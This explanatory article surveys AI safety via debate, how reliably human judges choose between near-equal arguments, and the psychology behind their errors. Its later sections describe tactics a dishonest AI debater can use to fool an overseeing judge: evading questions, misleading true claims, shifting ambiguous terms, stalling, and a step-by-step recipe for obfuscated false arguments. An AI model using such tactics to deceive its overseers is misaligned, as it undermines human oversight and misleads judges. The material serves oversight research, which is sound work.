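# How reliably human judges choose between equally plausible arguments in AI debate

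## What a debate asks of its judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. In most versions, the judge is a person who could not have answered the question alone. The judge's verdict becomes the reward in training, so the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins. The method can teach honesty only if judges reliably pick the true answer, including when both cases seem equally credible.

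The need for debate comes from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models. People score or rank a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rated highly. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), they often can't, because they have cognitive and ethical biases, they may know too little about the field, and some questions take more computation than anyone can do in the time. Julian Michael asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will produce models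 that merely sound truthful. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model may have no standard of truth apart from what people rate best.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of several proposed answers to it. All remain experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one in production.

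### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The two should be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Equal strength is easy to arrange by having a model argue against a copy of itself.

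Requiring debaters to state their answers first can help the honest one win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The AI judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters chose. The honest debater, which argued for the true digit, won 88.9% of the games when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the opponent could change its answer during the game.

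AI debate rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false claim has to fit with everything else the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't fit. For this to work, the judge must accept that one exposed flaw is enough to answer a case that rests on several arguments. Ordinary competitive debating has a different rule, under which speakers lose marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. The 2018 paper concedes that people may find the one-flaw rule unintuitive, and that a judge may still be swayed by a side's moving point after seeing its weak one refuted.

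A mathematical argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, supports the premise. A judge who can only check a finished answer directly can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists think is much larger. Go illustrates how this is possible. An amateur can't tell which professional is ahead in the middle of a game, but can check that both players follow the rules and can read the final score. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited in capacity, never makes an error. Human judges do make errors, and the proof doesn't show how many the method can tolerate.

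The original game does not require either debater to lie. Both may argue for the same answer, and the hope is that two strong debaters would both tell the truth. Experimenters usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, because an honest debater who beats every liar would show that honesty is the winning strategy.

Irving and Askell illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. The judge is the traveller, who has some sense of which places are attractive but knows little about them. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska seems to be winning. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer and loses. In another version of the debate, the Alaska debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the Bali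 debater replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the Bali debater points out that it is January and wins again.

The judge sees only one of these paths and has to treat its result as evidence about all the others. A skilled debater would foresee which line of argument would win and choose it, so if the best line of argument for Alaska still loses, the rest probably lose too. That inference depends on the debaters' skill and on the debate having run its course. The lead changed with each statement about the passport, so a judge who stopped one move early would have sent the traveller to Alaska. If a judge's opinion still swings with every statement when the debate reaches its limit, the verdict mostly depends on who spoke last. Irving, Christiano and Amodei regard such swings as a sign that the method isn't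 working, and suggest detecting them by asking judges for their opinion at several points in the debate.

### Why two arguments can look equally good

Sometimes the evidence is balanced. One of the vacation debaters might argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, and for some travellers this would be correct. A forced choice, in which the judge can't declare a tie, then rewards one debater arbitrarily. The 2018 paper proposes that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that position. Badly posed questions produce the same situation by accident. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each debate whether the official answer was correct, and the debaters marked 10% of the questions as completely arguable and another 3% as having a wrong official answer. From these responses, the researchers estimated that the highest accuracy a judge could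 expect was about 92.5%.

In other debates the evidence favours one side but the judge cannot check it. Irving and Askell give the extreme case of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. If the honest debater says the coin landed heads, the dishonest one can repeat everything they say, including how clearly it landed and how good the light was, and change only "heads" to "tails". The judge's accuracy cannot rise above 50% without at least one fact that does not depend on a debater's word, however intelligent or careful the judge is and however long the debate runs.

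That fact can be as small as one pixel. In another game from the same researchers, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They may say anything and draw rectangles to point things out to the judge, but each can reveal only one pixel. In their published example, the honest debater marks a dog's long, floppy ear, and the dishonest debater marks part of the same ear as a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that the cat's head would then be in a place where the photograph shows brick. The dishonest debater says the cat is behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that an edge would then run through a certain rectangle, which is all one colour, and the dishonest debater resigns. The pixel works mainly as a threat. A debater who hears a false claim about a pixel can win by revealing it, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounts to admitting that it's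 true. The honest side usually won these informal games, but Irving and Askell were wary of reading much into that, partly because human liars give themselves away when they have to invent details quickly, and an AI system might not.

On most real questions, the judge can check some things, but the decisive fact may be unavailable to the judge or buried in an argument so long that neither debater can locate the flaw (an obfuscated argument).

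The judge may also have everything needed to see the difference and still miss it. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, Irving and Askell allowed questions from the judge throughout, and every judge chose correctly. Style can also distract a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for instance, most judges sided with the debater whose case exploited a cognitive bias.

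Michael and colleagues' analysis of their judges' mistakes gives some idea of how common each situation is. Their debaters had read a short story and their judges had not. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater; in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held; and in 13% the question was faulty. The categories overlap, and the percentages are based on only about two dozen wrong verdicts. Still, many of the mistakes came from how judges used evidence they already had. Better instructions or more practice could plausibly help with those mistakes, but would not help the judge of the coin flip.

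### What a verdict is measured against

To test how good judges are, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not, each with a false answer plausible enough to give the dishonest debater a chance. They also need debaters with an advantage over the judge. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested giving debaters more information instead of better reasoning, by letting them read a source that the judge cannot see. Many later experiments use this information gap. In the Quanta Magazine article, Irving later asked in what way the debaters are supposed to know more, since an advantage in reasoning may not have the same effect as an advantage in information.

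The judge normally chooses between two answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but judges don't always start at that level. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they hadn't read, without help, and got 60% right; AI judges got 48%. Michael and colleagues instead asked each judge for a probability before the debate began, and in 91% of debates it lay between 45% and 55%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges were right only 41.3% of the time before they read anything, in an experiment designed so that about half of them would begin with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy after a debate is therefore hard to interpret without this unaided baseline, since a final accuracy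 of 55% would be a loss for people who began at 60% and a considerable gain for people who began at 41%.

The other standard comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single AI system, or a person standing in for one, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign the consultant the true answer half the time and the false answer otherwise, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, as would one who never did. Consultancy represents a worst case of RLHF, in which a single expert whom the judge can't trust tries to be believed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, who has to extract the evidence without an opponent's help. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of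 the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Beating consultancy is weak evidence for debate when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, because real systems presumably don't argue for falsehoods that often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes published criticism of this benchmark and uses open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to defend. Comparing debate with consultancy also combines two differences: in debate, the judge hears both cases, and the debaters answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates them with "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. Any gain from debate over double consultancy must come from rebuttal, which the 2018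 premise relies on.

### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points this out, the honest debater can do so and help the judge reason better than he or she could alone. But a dishonest debater can exploit a judge who welcomes any statement that confirms his or her biases, and training then produces systems skilled at doing this. If they are right, debate should help judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the judgment of those below it.

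They did not claim to know that the threshold exists. They called the model "only intuition" and said it could fail if the region between success and failure is very wide, or if the threshold varies so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold. The 2018 paper had raised the same doubt about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, it's not obvious that any reply will succeed.

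Later results don't show a clear threshold separating strong judges from weak ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge to supply the reward and found that a deliberately weakened judge gained more from an extra turn of rebuttal than the standard judge did. With that turn, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it. If there were a simple threshold and the weakened judge had fallen below it, that judge should have gained less than the standard one.

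In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people gained from debate, but the results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = .068). Both models had started far above the people. The comparison is rough because the experimenters balanced the people's starting beliefs but not those of these two models. Still, it counts against the idea that a judge who knows more about the subject will necessarily gain more from a debate. Irving and Askell had already distinguished subject knowledge from skill at evaluating arguments, and thought that this skill might carry over from one field to another even where expertise does not.

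## How people choose when two arguments seem equally strong

A judge who finds both debaters credible still has to name a winner. Psychologists have studied forced choices for about a century, mostly by having people compare simpler things, such as two weights or two faint lights. Their standard model explains why a feature with no bearing on the truth can decide a close debate but barely affect a lopsided one.

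### A model of the choice

Suppose the judge forms an impression of how strong each argument is. The impressions are noisy, in that the same judge reading the same debate on another day would rate both arguments a little differently. The judge picks whichever side seems stronger at the time. L. L. Thurstone set out a model of this kind in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. If the noise follows a bell curve, the judge's accuracy depends on a single number, d, which is the true side's typical lead divided by the noise in the difference between the two impressions:

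chance of a correct verdict = Φ(d)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. The judge is right half the time at d = 0 and about 84% of the time at d = 1. If the two impressions have noise σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation r, the noise in their difference is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂). Because of the last term, errors common to both sides cancel, so a judge who overrates both debaters equally makes no extra mistakes.

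In the model, the judge of the coin flip has a d of zero, and reducing the noise can't change that. If there is a real difference but the judge perceives it too noisily to rely on it, rereading or a clearer rebuttal can raise d.

Now add a presentation cue, meaning a feature such as length, jargon or speaking order that can sway a judge without bearing on the truth. If the cue is worth b to one side, in the same units as d, accuracy becomes Φ(d + b) when it favours the true answer and Φ(d − b) when it favours the false one. With a cue of 0.3, the numbers are:

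| True side's lead (d) | No cue | Cue favours true side | Cue favours false side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 66% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 79% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 96% | 88% |

At d = 0.1, the cue lowers the honest debater's win rate by 12 percentage points, turning a slight advantage into a losing position. At d = 1.5, it lowers the rate by about 5 points, and the honest debater still wins nearly nine times in ten. Irrelevant cues matter most when the arguments are nearly even, because many of the judge's impressions are then close enough to the dividing line for a small shift to change the decision.

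A cue that lands on either side at random does little harm on average. At d = 0.1, the judge is right in 66% of debates when the cue is on the true side and 42% when it is on the false side. The average is just under 54%, almost exactly what the judge would have scored without the cue. The cue does harm when a dishonest debater can control it and always puts it on the false side. Judges can therefore get a respectable average in an experiment that assigns cues at random, even if they would do badly against a debater that had learned to use them.

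Average accuracy can also hide a bias if the experimenter doesn't compare the two cases. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* describes the same problem in experiments where people say which of two time intervals contained a signal. Someone who leans towards the first interval scores better when the signal is in that interval, and a researcher who looked only at those trials would overestimate how well the person perceives the signal. (That literature usually uses d′, which divides by the noise in one impression instead of the noise in the difference, so d′ = 1 corresponds to about 76% correct.) Debate researchers can avoid this by running each debate both with the cue on the true side and with it on the false side. If judges are right 66% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second, those figures convert back to distances of about 0.4 and −0.2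 on the bell curve. Half their sum is d, and half their difference is b.

All these figures are illustrative and do not come from fitting the model to real debates. The model leaves out rebuttal, which can change how strong the other side's argument seems, and does not allow for a judge who notices a cue and discounts it. It also treats b as fixed, although training on verdicts would reward a debater for increasing it.

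The table also assumes that the true side seems at least as strong on average. If a false intuition makes the false argument seem stronger, d is negative, and more careful judging lowers accuracy. At d = −0.5, the judge is right 31% of the time. Halving the noise moves d to −1 and lowers accuracy to 16%, because the judge perceives the misleading difference more clearly. This is one way to interpret Irving and Askell's suspicion that debate amplifies whatever strengths or weaknesses a judge already has.

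### Confidence and hesitation

Even when forced to choose, judges feel surer of some verdicts than others. In the model, the natural measure of confidence is the size of the difference a judge perceives between the two sides. A verdict counts as confident if that difference exceeds one unit of noise. At d = 1.5, confident verdicts are right 99% of the time and the rest 80%. At d = 0.1, the figures are 58% and 52%.

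In the near-even debate, about a third of verdicts still count as confident, because noise alone sometimes makes one argument seem much better than the other and the judge cannot tell this from a real difference. If a cue of 0.3 favours the false side at d = 0.1, the judge is right less often when confident (35%) than when hesitant (45%). Carro and colleagues, however, found that their judges' highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable, as one would expect if the true side seemed stronger on average.

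Models of how a choice develops over time also predict how long people take to choose. In decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, a person's preference fluctuates as they consider each option, until they settle on one. In the simplest models of this type, the person chooses when the preference first reaches one of two thresholds. Strong evidence for one option moves the preference steadily towards that option's threshold, so the choice is quick and usually correct. When the evidence is evenly matched, the choice takes longest on average and random fluctuations determine the result.

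When the evidence is perfectly balanced, a judge who starts out leaning toward one answer is more likely to choose it. If the judge starts a third of the way from neutral to the threshold for that answer, they will choose it two thirds of the time. Time pressure increases the effect because a hurried judge settles for a lower threshold, so the same initial leaning covers more of the distance. Taking more care moves the thresholds apart and brings that rate closer to 50%, but it can't raise accuracy above 50% if the arguments contain nothing to separate the answers.

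A judge may take a long time over a debate because the arguments are close or because one of them conflicts with the judge's beliefs, so a slow verdict is ambiguous evidence of a close debate. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, and judged those arguments weaker. The length and difficulty of the text also affect reading time.

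### Memory and the last word

Judges also have to remember what they read. Working memory, which holds the few items a person can think about at once, is much too small for a long exchange, so by the end a judge relies partly on an impression of the earlier turns. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep their judges' attention, but a debate with three turns a side could still run to 600 words. In the model, forgetting adds noise, and if it doubles the noise in a debate where d was 1, accuracy falls from 84% to 69%.

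Forgetting may also favour the side that speaks last. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* considers people who give too little weight to their existing beliefs each time new evidence arrives. Their final opinion depends more on what they saw last (a recency effect), whereas an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in any order. Suppose two debaters alternate, every statement is equally strong, and the judge keeps 80% of the accumulated belief each time a new statement is added. If belief is measured as log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, the second speaker leads by a fifth of a statement after two statements. The lead grows with more turns of the same quality, to about two fifths after six statements and close to 0.56 in a very long debate.

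Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) leads to a similar prediction. It treats the current opinion as an anchor that each new piece of evidence moves up or down. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model's key assumption as a contrast effect, in which a strongly held belief loses more from contrary evidence and gains less from supporting evidence than a weakly held one. In a simple version, a supporting argument of weight w closes a fraction w of the gap between the current belief and certainty, and an opposing argument of the same weight reduces the belief by a fraction w.

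Suppose a judge starts at 50% and reads two equally strong arguments, each with a weight of 0.4. If the supporting argument comes first, belief rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the opposing argument comes first, belief falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. In both cases, the judge sides with whoever spoke last. But two supporting arguments of different strengths lead to the same final belief in either order. The model thus predicts strong recency for conflicting evidence, which a debate always presents, and no order effect for consistent evidence.

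Experiments broadly support this. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), people showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the two items were further apart in perceived value. The simple version also predicts this second result, since cutting both weights from 0.4 to 0.2 shrinks the difference between the two orders from 16 points to 4. Recency persisted even after the experimenters trained people in the task. Practice with feedback didn't remove it either in the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010). Participants classified a series of planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, a route and an identification signal. They learned over many trials how far to trust each clue, but the order of the clues still affected their beliefs.

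Professional expertise may not help much. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a study in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first, although every physician saw both.

The last speaker doesn't always have the advantage, because early information sometimes counts for more (a primacy effect). *Learning about causal relations that change over time* gives the example that people judge a stranger more favourably when they hear about the good traits before the bad ones. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, a recency effect, where later information counts for more, is most likely when people revise their opinion after each item. The 2018 proposal's idea of questioning judges during the debate to detect swings in opinion might therefore increase those swings by encouraging judges to update after every turn.

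Experimenters can limit order effects more easily than they can train judges to resist them. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn without seeing the other's, and swapped the order in which judges read the two arguments.

### Beliefs the judge brings

In the classic experiment on prior beliefs, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*) recruited 48 undergraduates with strong views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters crime and one concluding the opposite, along with criticisms of their methods. The researchers varied which study came first and which method went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion had the better method overall. On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well each study was conducted, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study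 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points higher.

After reading the same evidence, students who were supporters also said they had become more supportive, and opponents said they had become more opposed. This result made the experiment famous, but it has held up much less well than the first. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out that Lord and colleagues asked people how much they thought their attitudes had changed, but did not measure the attitudes again. Later studies reproduced the reported polarisation but did not find actual polarisation. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, concluded that people sometimes move from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

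The 1979 experiment also couldn't show how the evidence itself affected people's opinions, because everyone saw one study on each side. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, adapted the 1979 materials and randomly assigned people to different mixtures, from two studies against deterrence to two in favour. The experiment had 686 participants, according to the *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Going from the most negative mixture to the most positive raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. Across this and two other experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. However, Guess and Coppock warned that people might react differently in the middle of a hostile argument.

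The biased ratings, however, replicated almost unchanged. Guess and Coppock (2020) report in an appendix that, in a direct replication within the same experiment, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points better conducted and opponents rated the other study 2.8 points better.

The model of the choice shows how the two findings are compatible. A prior belief acts like a cue, shifting the judge's impression by b towards the answer they already favour. New evidence then moves judges on both sides by roughly the same amount in the same direction. An honest debater can therefore expect good evidence to help even with a judge who favours the other answer, though that judge may still choose wrongly. When the two arguments are nearly even, the evidence moves judges very little, so their prior beliefs determine the choice.

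A judge who favors the argument that fits their prior beliefs isn't necessarily being irrational. If someone has good reason to think a claim is true, a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake, so it makes sense to trust that study less. Prior beliefs should affect how good an argument looks on a Bayesian account, which treats beliefs as probabilities to revise in light of evidence. This is a problem for debate when the judge's prior is wrong.

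Recent work suggests that people's beliefs strongly affect how they rate arguments, even when they can tell good arguments from bad. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann report three experiments in which people stated their beliefs about political claims and rated an argument for each claim. People rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but belief affected the ratings more than quality did. According to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, the effect of belief in the first experiment was roughly three times that of quality. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, in case the opening questions had primed them, and the result was the same.

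Their third experiment comes closest to a choice between equally strong arguments. Some of the arguments contained evidence on both sides of the issue. For each topic, the researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version from essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions, so there was little in them to justify preferring one. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning.

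In a follow-up, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than internally inconsistent ones. Ratings were 1.2 points higher when people completely agreed with the conclusion than when they completely disagreed. Belief raised the ratings of good and inconsistent arguments by about the same amount, as a cue does in the model. An earlier analysis gives some reason to doubt this. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) sorted the ratings into strong and weak, applied signal detection methods, and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad.

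The 2025 experiment also tested whether memory explains the effect. An argument that fits people's beliefs might remind them of other points in its favour, which they might then credit to the argument. If so, they should later recognise more of its sentences and also "recognise" sentences it never contained. A surprise memory test did not consistently show this, and the researchers suggest that people may use their beliefs to aid memory only when the task is difficult. Following a long technical debate is difficult, so judges who lose track might fill the gaps with what they already believed, but the participants in this experiment did not read debates.

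It's hard to say how much of this carries over to AI debate. Comparing the two extremes of belief with one gap in argument quality doesn't show that belief matters more in general, because quality would have looked more important if the bad arguments had been worse. The claims were political, while a debate about a software bug or an unfamiliar chemical may involve no strong beliefs. Participants also rated one argument at a time, with no opposing debater to point out its flaws. The evidence comes largely from one research group. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, which Deans-Browne also led.

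The format of a debate could make biased reading easier. *When the Shot Backfires* (2025) reports an argument that presenting both sides together encourages people to pick the side they like, whereas a single consistent body of evidence leaves them less to choose from. A debater's tone could also matter. In an experiment described in *Confronting Core Issues*, the language model GPT-3 wrote personalised arguments against people's most deeply held political positions, and people became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. An honest debater would probably do better to correct a judge politely.

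### Ease of reading

Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in a statement. People tend to rate fluent statements as truer, for example when the print is clear or the claim sounds familiar. This shortcut is reasonable in everyday life, since people hear true claims more often than any particular false one, and a consistent account is easier to follow than a muddled one. It is less reliable in a debate because each debater controls the wording. The true answer may need a qualification or an unfamiliar term that the false answer does not, and the judge may then mistake the extra effort of reading it for a weakness in the argument.

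People don't always prefer the argument that's easier to follow, though. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, some arguments only appealed to a well-known figure, while others gave contradictory evidence. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the appeals were much easier to follow, but participants rated the contradictory arguments higher. They seem to have given those arguments some credit for offering evidence and missed the contradiction.

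## How a false case is made to look as good as a true one

Presentation cues and prior beliefs matter most when two arguments seem nearly even. A dishonest debater therefore only has to make the false answer look about as good as the true one. Much of what researchers know about how to do this comes from debates between people, which a team at OpenAI began running in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the early debates and the rules that came out of them. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a tactic that none of the team's rules could stop.

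### The physics debates

The researchers took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but they preferred physics because the judge would find the concepts themselves confusing. This gave the debaters an advantage in understanding as well as in information.

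The debaters knew more physics than the judges and had thought about the problems beforehand. The target was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

At first, debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and the judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers tended to rush. The team then switched to better judges, who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless reading was not the whole problem.

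For later debates, the team recruited judges through another online service, Positly. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement excluded people who might have solved the debate question unaided.

This work was exploratory. The team looked for ways in which debates failed, changed the rules and tried again, often playing the debaters themselves. Barnes said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it. The work is good evidence that certain tactics exist, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

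### Tactics and the rules against them

Debate relies on the honest debater to show the judge the weak point in a false case. In the free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often prevent this by not answering questions directly. In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question. After a few such exchanges, judges had trouble remembering which questions were unanswered. The debaters often ended up repeating their most compelling points in slightly different words.

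A judge with perfect reading comprehension could have the same difficulty. Barnes gave Filan the example of two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. A layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can, so Barnes wanted rules that would use their knowledge.

The team responded by structuring the debate. In each round, each debater makes an argument of two to four short claims and then objects to parts of the other's argument. The debater who made the argument either concedes an objection or challenges it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

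Barnes and colleagues give the example of a dispute about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine and the honest debater says eight. In the next round, they disagree about whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and in the round after that, about whether there are two or one between 5 and 10, which leaves the judge only a handful of numbers to check.

Narrowing the debate like this let a dishonest debater use a different tactic, making several true claims that together suggested something false. For example, they might point out that ice is less dense than water and that some of it floats above the surface, leaving the judge to infer that melting will raise the level. Both claims are true, so an honest debater who has to attack one of them can't find a false one. The team therefore added a question to each round about which answer its claims best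 supported. The honest debater could then make the debate about the misleading implication.

Barnes and colleagues also noticed that honest debaters did worse when their opponent set the terms of the discussion and they could only criticise. The dishonest debater often divided the problem in an unhelpful way and then said true things within that framework. Under the revised rules, both sides had to present a positive case, and they wrote at the same time so that neither could frame the question first.

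#### Words with two meanings

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that X is true and that X implies their answer. If X has two meanings, it may be true in one sense and imply the answer only in the other. When the opponent disputes X, the debater defends the first meaning; when the opponent disputes the implication, the debater switches to the second. (Philosophers call a similar move the motte-and-bailey fallacy.)

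In the prime number example, the dishonest debater's phrase "between 5 and 10" works this way. If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater's total counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the total no longer counts 5 twice, but the range contains only one prime.

In the physics debates, ambiguous terms made false arguments look sound, sometimes by accident and sometimes by design. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more than it did before, but the whole iceberg, including the air, does not, so nothing overflows. The honest debater could explain this, but the explanation took up a lot of the available text and was hard for a judge to follow. Penalising every ambiguous statement wouldn't have helped, because honest debaters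 can't define every term in 250 characters either.

The team's solution was to let debaters cross-examine saved copies of their opponents. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at the time, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it can't choose a meaning that avoids the attack. An honest debater can ask the copy several times and show the judge any contradiction between its answers. If the answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false.

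Developers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so when an answer surprised the other side, the human debaters approximated a saved copy by going back to an earlier point in the debate. This required some good faith. Barnes and Christiano describe an alternative in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

#### Stalling

A dishonest debater could also try to keep the debate from reaching a claim the judge could check. If a randomly chosen debater picked each new topic, the dishonest one could return to the same question whenever they were chosen. Barnes told Filan that she was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually produced draws would be useless.

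The team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, because exposing the flaw will win the debate and recover the lost points. A dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points without finding a flaw. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends.

A dishonest debater can stall without repeating an argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers misleading arguments that are quick to make but slow to refute, which a dishonest debater can keep producing until the judge "runs out of patience" and falls back on a first impression. In one of the paper's formal examples, the honest debater has to reveal all K facts to prove the answer, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid revealing any of them. As K grows, a debate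 of fixed length favours the dishonest side more, even if the honest debater knows exactly what to say.

### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The rules for structured debate, cross-examination and payment all assume that the honest debater knows where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes found a case where this wasn't true while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it did if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue the opposite using Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't say which step was at fault.

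The judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, since a layperson would have to weigh two large arguments against each other, which the debate was supposed to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano later found that a dishonest debater could construct such arguments deliberately. Their method is roughly as follows:

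1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that an honest debater might plausibly make this claim, and that it is substantial enough to support your answer if the judge accepts it.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
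5. Defend each of these two points in the same way, and keep going.

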